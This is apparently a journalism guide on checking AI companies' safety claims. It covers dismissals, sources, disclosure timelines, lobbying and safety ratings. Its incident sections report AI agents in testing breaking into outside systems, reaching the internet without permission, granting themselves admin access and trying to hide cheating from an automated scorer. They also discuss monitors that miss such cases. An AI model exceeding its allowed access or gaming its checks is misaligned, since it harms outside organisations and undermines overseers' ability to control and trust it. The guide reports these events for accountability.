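Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. METR was among the embedded evaluators that OpenAI announced in November, so the work did not end. The announcement doesn't show why OpenAI fired Korbak and colleagues, or whether METR's access is now narrower. A reporter could ask METR about its access.

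The reporter could ask OpenAI which rules the three broke, when it wrote them, who investigated, whether the board's safety committee reviewed the investigation, and whether others who did the same things kept their jobs. Companies often answer that they can't discuss personnel matters. The reporter can then ask the former employees for written permission for the company to discuss their cases. If they refuse, or they agree and the company still won't talk, the reporter should include that in the story.

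Headlines about the case were often overstated. The Associated Press headline on a story by Chan (2026), "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", implies that the dispute caused the dismissals, which OpenAI denies. AFP wrote in its headline that the researchers "say they were fired over safety warnings", but only Balesni's statement comes close to that. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) was more careful because "it says" attributes the accusation to OpenAI. However, "parts ways" is OpenAI's own euphemism for firing people.

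Calling the three "whistleblowers" implies that they exposed wrongdoing, and calling them "leakers" implies that they are guilty. A fair version would be: "OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they acted within the company's norms, and one believes they were fired for putting safety first. OpenAI denies this and has not said which rules it means."

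### Working with an inside source

Employees should not contact a reporter from a work computer, phone or network, because the company can monitor all three. An encrypted app such as Signal on a personal phone is safer, and many newsrooms also run SecureDrop, a system for receiving documents anonymously. The reporter and the source should agree at the start on whether the story may quote the source and how it will describe them, because "a member of the safety team" may identify someone if the team has six people.

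Documents can also give a source away. In 2017, The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret report to check that it was genuine. Investigators could tell that the copy was a printout, and they found that six people had printed the report but only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. She went to prison. A reporter who wants a company to confirm a document should describe or retype the relevant part, though unusual wording may still reveal which copy it came from.

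Sources also need to understand their legal risk, which a lawyer should explain rather than a reporter. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, gives free legal help. A lawyer may suggest going to California's attorney general first, because the state's SB 53 protects employees who report to that office but not those who go to a newspaper.

The reporter then has to find out how the source knows. "They skipped the biology tests" could come from someone who ran the testing schedule and saw the tests removed, or from someone who heard a colleague complain at lunch. Useful questions are "What did you see yourself?", "Who else was there?" and "What is written down?" Haugen's account was hard to dismiss because she had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, so Facebook could only dispute what they meant.

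Without documents, the reporter needs a second witness who learned of the matter independently. Two people who heard the same rumour in the same meeting count as one source. People outside the company can sometimes help. For example, an evaluator may know whether it received the model when the company says it did, but it may not want to answer if it depends on the company for access.

Every source has motives. A fired employee may want revenge, a current one may want to win an internal argument, and someone who still owns shares has a reason to play down problems before a sale. The reporter should ask what the source would gain or lose from the story and tell readers about any large stake, though a motive doesn't make a statement false.

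Even an honest source with no grudge sees only part of what happens at a large company. An engineer who says nobody tested a model for biological risks may not know that another team did, or that the company hired SecureBio to do it. The reporter should put the specific allegation to the company and give it time to reply. If the company names the team and the date of the test, the reporter can ask the source about those details. A vague denial doesn't refute the allegation, but the reporter still has only one source for it.

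### Resignations and silence

Resignations attract attention because the person gives something up. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender reports that Coxon gave up equity by leaving. This makes the warning more likely to be sincere, though a reporter could ask how much equity Coxon had earned in four months.

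Coxon's warning was about what AI developers believe and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, which confirms that some of them hold this belief but doesn't show that it is correct. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Coxon was due to testify a month later at a New York City Council hearing, at the request of a council speaker who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. A legislator at such a hearing could ask whether Coxon saw anything at Anthropic that contradicts the company's published documents.

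People also leave for different reasons. Kokotajlo and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in spring 2024. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in the company, while Sutskever praised it and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally (Fortune, 2024). When more safety researchers left that summer, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected they shared his worries, but he could not speak for all of them.

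Early in 2026, the American radio station KFGO reported "alarm bells" from three OpenAI employees in one week. One had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Another had opposed a plan for AI erotica before OpenAI fired her. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The third was worried about job losses. None of the three cases was about catastrophic risk, so it would be wrong to count them as warnings about it.

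Clusters of departures also happen by chance. Suppose a safety team has 100 people and 15 of them leave in an ordinary year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that three or more will leave in any given month is about 13%, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 82%. A reporter who sees three departures should find out the team's usual rate and ask each person why they left before writing about an exodus.

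Silence is even harder to interpret, because staff who say nothing may be content or may fear losing their jobs, shares or visas. If a contract forbids criticism, former employees may stay quiet whether or not the company has a problem, so their silence is almost no evidence either way.

Staff silence about a safety claim is slightly stronger evidence for it at a company where people have criticised their employer openly and kept their jobs. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's staff have spoken publicly about extinction. But both companies' leaders have also called for caution, so these examples don't show that an employee could safely say a particular claim in a system card was false.

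When someone leaves a safety team without explanation, a reporter can ask whether they have signed anything that limits what they may say about the company. OpenAI's old agreements barred former employees from answering that question.

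## Comparing what a company says with what it does

A reporter without an inside source can still learn a lot about a company's conduct from lobbying forms, election filings, court papers and reports from businesses the company has harmed. These documents are often public, and the company can't edit them. They are most useful when the reporter records them, with dates, alongside the company's own claims.

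### Building the record

Each entry in the record starts with the exact words of a claim, its date and a saved copy of the page. It then describes the relevant conduct, with its own date and source, and includes the company's explanation if it has given one. It is best to write down the claim and decide what would contradict it before searching, because someone who starts from a scandal can nearly always find an old sentence that the scandal seems to contradict. The record should also include the promises a company kept, because readers can't tell from broken promises alone whether one company breaks its promises more often than another.

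| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report from a victim | When the harm began and who noticed | The victim may not know who did it |
| Court papers | Internal messages and sworn statements | A complaint gives only one side |
| Federal lobbying forms | Spending per quarter, topics and bills | They don't say whether the company was for or against a bill |
| Election filings | Donors to political committees, and which races they spent on | Some nonprofits need not name their donors |
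| Letters on bills | The company's position and its reasons | A trade group may do the opposing instead |
| Job listings | Which teams the company wants to build | The company writes them, and may never hire anyone |
| Release dates | How long testers had before a launch | The company may have changed the model in between |

Incident databases are better for finding leads than for confirming facts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that places the incidents between April and July, but Anthropic later disclosed another from January.

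### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the July 17 contact comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

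| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
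| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first signs to understand what its agents were doing, and then only one day to tell the public. However, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying quiet.

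The accounts differ on when the companies first communicated. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which four people, including a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the date as July 20. They may not have counted a customer's enquiry. Both dates should stay on the record until someone produces the message.

The incident is most relevant to OpenAI's claims about containment and monitoring. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The claim about discovery is accurate about the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alert, and readers could easily be left thinking that OpenAI had caught it itself. On isolation, OpenAI's later timeline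 shows that agents in training had reached the internet in May.

A week later, in another narrowly worded update, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Axios reports that a model from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next product, had given itself administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. OpenAI may not have known this when it wrote the update, but a reader who took the update as clearing Astra would have been misled.

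OpenAI also revised its account of the agents' goal. It had first said they were trying to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer.

The 37-page technical report is a good disclosure with some gaps. Forlini notes that it omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI also asked the outside reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in May and June and the company's response afterwards. A reporter who wants to know why staff let the test continue on June 27 therefore has only OpenAI's account to rely on.

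OpenAI says that the monitors that check its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, so the second claim is weak evidence about how the system would handle a different kind of incident.

### Anthropic's unsealed tests

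OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

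The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the three incidents on July 24. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. So Anthropic took about three months to notice the first incident, and told the public six days after finding all three.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything, so Anthropic might have been able to keep the incidents quiet for a long time. That makes its disclosure stronger evidence of openness than OpenAI's.

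Anthropic later published a longer assessment, which changed several statements in the first.

| July 30 | Later assessment |
|---|---|
| A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents | The search had missed some records; they contained a fourth incident, from January |
| The models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise | The models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it |
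| The newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, which gave "cautious optimism" | In most reruns the same model carried on, so its stopping may have been luck |

Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed from what they said, and it blamed its wish to publish quickly. A company can handle this trade-off between speed and accuracy by labelling its first account as preliminary, as Anthropic partly did. The record should show both versions with their dates, so that nobody quotes the July explanation as current.

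The earlier claims most affected are in Anthropic's system cards, which had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. It has since searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. It has also agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, in which its staff may share confidential information.

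Outsiders can test whether a company's disclosures are complete by sending it questions and publishing a list of the ones it doesn't answer. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on August 10 and received a reply on August 24. In a second letter, Casar (2026) listed the questions Anthropic had not answered, including whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There had been others, and Anthropic says it found the overlooked records in August, so a reporter could ask whether it had already done so when it replied to Casar.

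Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards in its products would have prevented all three incidents, because nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. According to the later assessment, Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three, but a separate safeguard for Claude's coding tools would have blocked only two, and a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying case.

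### Why openness can look like failure

A company that searches hard for its own failures and publishes them will seem to have more failures than a company that does neither. Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year, detects nine and discloses all nine. Company B has 40, detects 10 and discloses five. A newspaper that ranked them by disclosed incidents would call B the safer company, although B had four times as many incidents as A.

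Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during a test that Irregular was also running. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July, around the time Anthropic reported its own findings to Irregular. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. During those seven weeks, readers saw headlines about OpenAI and Anthropic but none about Google.

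Google's stated reason for not disclosing the cases was that Gemini did no harm to the companies and stopped once it determined they were real (Willison, 2026). Google also says it contacted those affected. These are fair reasons for treating the cases as less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. They don't explain why the public should not have heard that a third major company had the same problem when legislators were asking how widespread it was.

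Meta confirmed a similar case in August. The Information had published the story earlier that day, according to The News. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective, and a reporter can check whether Meta published one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: who found it? | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Apparently Irregular | Unclear |
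| Detection: how long before the company knew? | 9 days | About 3 months for the April case, 7 for the January one | About 2 months | Unclear |
| Speed: how long from knowing to telling the public? | 1 day | 6 days for the first three | About 7 weeks | Unclear, but a news report came first |
| Completeness: what did it publish? | A technical report, with an outside review of one week | Two accounts, the second correcting the first, and one full transcript | A short statement | A short statement and a promise of more |

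Anthropic has disclosed more incidents than any other company in this group, but it arguably has the best disclosure record. Its detection was poor, and Casar had reason to doubt that the company would have found the cases without OpenAI's example. Google's disclosure was the slowest of the three that can be timed. None of this shows which company's models are safest, because outsiders don't know how thoroughly Google and Meta searched for incidents.

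The counts are also hard to compare because companies define incidents differently. Anthropic's count of four excludes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent bodies to verify companies' safety. Their claim about disclosure fits Anthropic well, but Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and journalists forced the cases at Meta and Google into public view. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when someone else might reveal the problem first.

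A fair comparison would read, "Anthropic found three break-ins by its models and publicly disclosed them within a week. Google confirmed three by its own model when a newspaper asked, about seven weeks after it learned of them."

### Supporting regulation, and supporting a bill

Most large AI companies say they favour regulation. They can say this without backing any specific rules until someone writes a bill, so the record should list each company's position bill by bill. In California, the legislature's published analyses name a bill's registered supporters and opponents.

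California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter than the later SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. The same month, it supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-made content. Meta objected that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for what other people did with openly released models. Anthropic disliked an early version that allowed penalties before any harm had occurred and gave a new state agency power over technical standards. After lawmakers changed the bill, Anthropic told Governor Newsom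 that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

A company can consistently support one bill and oppose another, since requiring labels is very different from imposing liability for a disaster. Readers can test a stated objection by checking what the company does once the objection no longer applies. Anthropic moved towards support when lawmakers met many of its requests. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is harder to test, because Congress has passed no comparable law. Altman asked senators in 2023 for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. In 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Competition with China may have changed his mind, but anyone who quotes the first statement should also quote the second.

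Readers can also check whether a company has ever supported a rule that would force it to do something expensive and new. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but that law mainly required publications and procedures that Anthropic already had, so the endorsement committed it to little that was new. Its hedged support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence that it would accept such a rule. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. That criticism fits SB 53 poorly because the law's main duties don't apply to smaller companies.

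### Following the money

The table shows positions on the two California bills alongside political spending. The lobbying totals for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on the Financial Times. Meta's total comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Meta's election budget, citing The New York Times. Details of donations to political networks come from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

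| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Asked that compliance with federal or EU arrangements count instead | Called it a positive step |
| Federal lobbying in 2026 | $3.53 million, January to June | $2.22 million, January to June | $5.9 million, July to September |
| Election-related money | At least $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First; $1 million to Public First from its chief executive | None listed for the company; its president is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future | $65 million set aside to elect AI-friendly state officials |

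The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show which side it took. Anthropic outspent OpenAI while asking for more regulation. The topics Anthropic lobbied on included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Totals can also include lobbying unrelated to AI. Meta spent more on federal lobbying in three months than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in six, but it also lobbies on other matters. To learn what a company wanted, a reporter has to compare the bills named in the company's lobbying disclosure with its letters, or ask the legislators it met.

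Election money is easier to interpret because the two main networks have opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections.

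Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts their combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures, so a story should say whose count it uses. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

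OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, although it preferred a federal law. Its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund the campaign against one of the law's authors. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so the record should list it under their names, not as OpenAI's spending. The donation still matters because a legislator considering sponsoring the next safety bill may worry more about an $8 million campaign than about a company's polite letter.

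Anthropic barred the nonprofit it funded from spending the gift on elections, but a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's spending matches its policy goals, and Meta's mostly matches its opposition to state rules. OpenAI has the largest mismatch, between the company's statements and its president's donations.

Election filings have gaps too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules. A reporter could write: "OpenAI welcomed New York's AI safety law. Its president is a major donor to a political network that spent more than $8.1 million to defeat the law's co-author. OpenAI is not listed as a donor."

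## Using scorecards and public verdicts

Compiling such a record for one company can take weeks, and few readers will do it for several. They can instead use ratings, which reduce a large amount of evidence to a grade, or open letters, which state a verdict signed by many well-known people. Readers still need to know what the raters or signers looked at and how much of the result is opinion.

### How the AI Safety Index works

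The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws, and sorted them into six domains. They collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged each company's grades within each domain, then averaged the six results to get an overall score.

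| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
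| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The evidence sheets, which take up most of the full report, list facts about each company that anyone can check for every indicator. The grades are judgements, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. A reader can therefore see what the reviewers read about Meta's governance, but not how they arrived at a D+ or how much they disagreed.

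The sheets and the reviewers' comments are usually more useful than the grades. A legislator who wants to know whether Meta's board could stop a dangerous release can't learn that from Meta's overall D+. But one reviewer commented that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. The legislator can then check that comment against the framework and see whether Meta has changed anything since June.

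Because of the June cut-off, the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's disclosures about its own tests, or OpenAI's pauses and dismissals. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". In August, METR's staff began eleven weeks of work inside the company, so anyone quoting that comment now should give its date.

The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little about them, a problem that also affected the scores for the 2023 White House commitments. xAI answered the survey for the December 2025 edition but not for this one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that people had used its chatbot,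 Grok, to make sexual images of minors, but some of the drop may be due to the unanswered survey.

An average can also hide the fact a reader cares about most. Anthropic got the best grade for current harms even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school during the US campaign against Iran. A reader who cares most about military use should rely on the sheet for that indicator rather than the B-.

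### The publisher's own views

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing, so they probably have little effect on the overall score. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

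These views could make every company's grades harsher. It is less obvious why they would favour Anthropic over Google, except that Anthropic has supported more of the laws such groups want and the index counts policy engagement. A reader who distrusts the institute can still find the original documents through the evidence sheets.

### What a letter grade can turn on

OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, but its grade fell from C+ to C, which looks like a decline in safety. On the American scale the institute uses, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. The institute rounds down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+.

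A rough calculation shows how little that is. Suppose all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in all six domains, for a total of 42 grades. Raising one reviewer's grade in one domain from C to C+ would have added 0.3 to that grade and 0.3 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.007, to the overall score. Three such changes would have added 0.021, enough for OpenAI to keep its C+. But not every reviewer graded every domain, and the institute doesn't say how many graded each one. With four reviewers per domain, two changes would have been enough.

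Two of the eight December reviewers also left between the editions, one new reviewer joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Any of these changes could move a score by 0.03, so the drop is very weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful, even though "OpenAI's safety grade slips to C" would be an accurate headline.

Letter grades can also make unequal changes look the same. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.10, a C. Its score then rose by 0.21 points and fell by 0.03, and each change moved its grade by one step.

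The order of the leading companies is more reliable than their letter grades. OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, and closing that gap would take about 38 one-step changes. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 points apart, so it isn't meaningful which of them came fifth.

A company can also move up a ranking while its grade gets worse. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI "now leads" in risk assessment, with a C+. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a B in that domain in December. Anthropic also had a B then, and its score evidently fell further.

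### Quoting the right table

The grade table is the safest part of the index to quote. OpenAI's 2.28 is listed as a C+ in one place in the full report's text but as a C in the tables, which is correct on the institute's own scale. Axios reported the C. A reporter who copied the grade from the text would have published an error and missed the only grade change among the top three companies.

Before concluding that a news story has a grade wrong, a reader should check which edition of the index it describes. An Asianet Newsable story correctly gives OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C- from the July 2025 edition, which rated only seven companies. Each grade is one step below the company's December 2025 grade. The institute has now published two editions called "Summer", so a story should also give the year.

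### Why other ratings disagree

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. IBM came first with 95, and the average was 41. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies' written safety frameworks follow the principles of risk management. In July 2025 it gave no company more than 35%.

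| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 22% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 18% |

Among these five companies, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in all three columns, but the order in between varies. Google discloses more than OpenAI according to the transparency index, but SaferAI rated its framework much weaker. DeepSeek, which has no safety framework and got an F from the Future of Life Institute, scored 32 for transparency, one point more than Meta. The scores also date from different times, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so a story about the companies today should use the newer scores.

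These ratings can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a company can describe its training data in detail and have no plan for a dangerous model, or write an excellent plan and then ignore it. IBM scored 95 because it answered nearly all the researchers' questions about its models. The score doesn't measure whether those models are safer than Anthropic's.

None of the three ratings measures how likely a company's models are to cause a disaster, and nobody knows how to measure that well. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring actual safety in its "current harms" domain, which uses safety benchmarks and records of incidents. It warns that this probably understates the harm, because problems such as users' growing dependence on chatbots are hard to count.

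Agreement between ratings is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the raters borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading. Reviewers can still reach different results from similar indicators. SaferAI rated Meta's framework slightly higher than Google's in July 2025, but five months later the institute's reviewers gave Google a C+ and Meta a D+. Google had published a new version in between, which may explain part of the difference.

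Which rating to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The transparency index suits a researcher who wants to know which companies reveal their training data, while SaferAI's ratings suit a regulator comparing written policies. These ratings are all too old to show what a company did last month.

### "Not a safe AI company"

A coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says that Anthropic, which had come first in the index four months earlier, "is not a safe AI company". The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

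The signers argue that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public, while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement to the press. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges from that announcement: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

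Readers can check most of the statement's claims one at a time. Anthropic did drop the promise in February, but the word "quietly" is wrong because the company announced the change openly. Anyone can search Anthropic's prospectus to see what the company told investors about self-improving AI.

The statement that people signed accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, while the press release, which they didn't sign, accuses it of weakening bills. The charge of weakening bills is partly true of California's vetoed SB 1047, which Anthropic asked lawmakers to soften before giving it qualified support. The center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill, so it was a party to that dispute.

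Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told reporters that the signers "disagree on almost everything". Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had all signed for the same reason. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he presumably objects more to Anthropic's lobbying than to its speed. The founder of PauseAI, who also signed, is presumably more concerned about the speed.

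The signers' fame is a poor guide to their knowledge of Anthropic. They include three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, a former prime minister of Nepal, and novelists. Others, such as Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, research AI safety. Some have ties to other AI companies. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. A reporter can say how many people signed, but should then interview a signer who has studied the company's safeguards.

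Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company wants "a race to the top on safety" and aims to show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

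### First place and still unsafe

In its claim about its safeguards, Anthropic compares itself with its rivals. The signers say that Anthropic falls short of what safety requires, but they don't say that any rival does better, so the company's claim and their verdict can both be true.

A company can be much safer than its rivals and still fall far short of a reviewer's safety standard. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said in the December 2025 edition that companies should prove they can keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Suppose Anthropic's risk were one in 1,000 and every rival's were one in 100 (both figures are invented). Anthropic would then be ten times safer than its rivals, but its risk would still be 100,000 times Russell's limit.

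The index contains both kinds of verdict. Anthropic came first, but its grade for existential safety was a D+, and a reviewer called its plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, and so did David Krueger, another of the index's reviewers. They could sign it without changing their minds. A fair summary of both documents is: "Anthropic ranked first of nine companies for its safety practices in July, with a C+. In November, more than 1,000 people, including one of the reviewers behind that ranking, signed a statement saying the company is not safe."

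The statement never defines "safe", so no evidence could prove its verdict wrong. A reporter can ask signers what Anthropic would have to do to be called safe. One signer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives part of an answer in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares has no confident view on whether a company may build such a dangerous technology because it would do so more safely than its competitors, but is confident that one that does must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. Outsiders can compare that demand with what Anthropic says in public and what it asks legislators to do.

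"Safest AI company" can also mislead as a description of first place in the index, because the reviewers graded practices, and a company with better practices can still be more dangerous if its models are more powerful. Suppose company A's models would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent nine out of ten disasters. Company B has no safeguards, but its weaker models have only a 0.5% chance of causing one. A would deserve the better grade, but its remaining 1% risk would be twice B's. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". That claim also compares companies, and Anthropic's first place in the index doesn't refute it.
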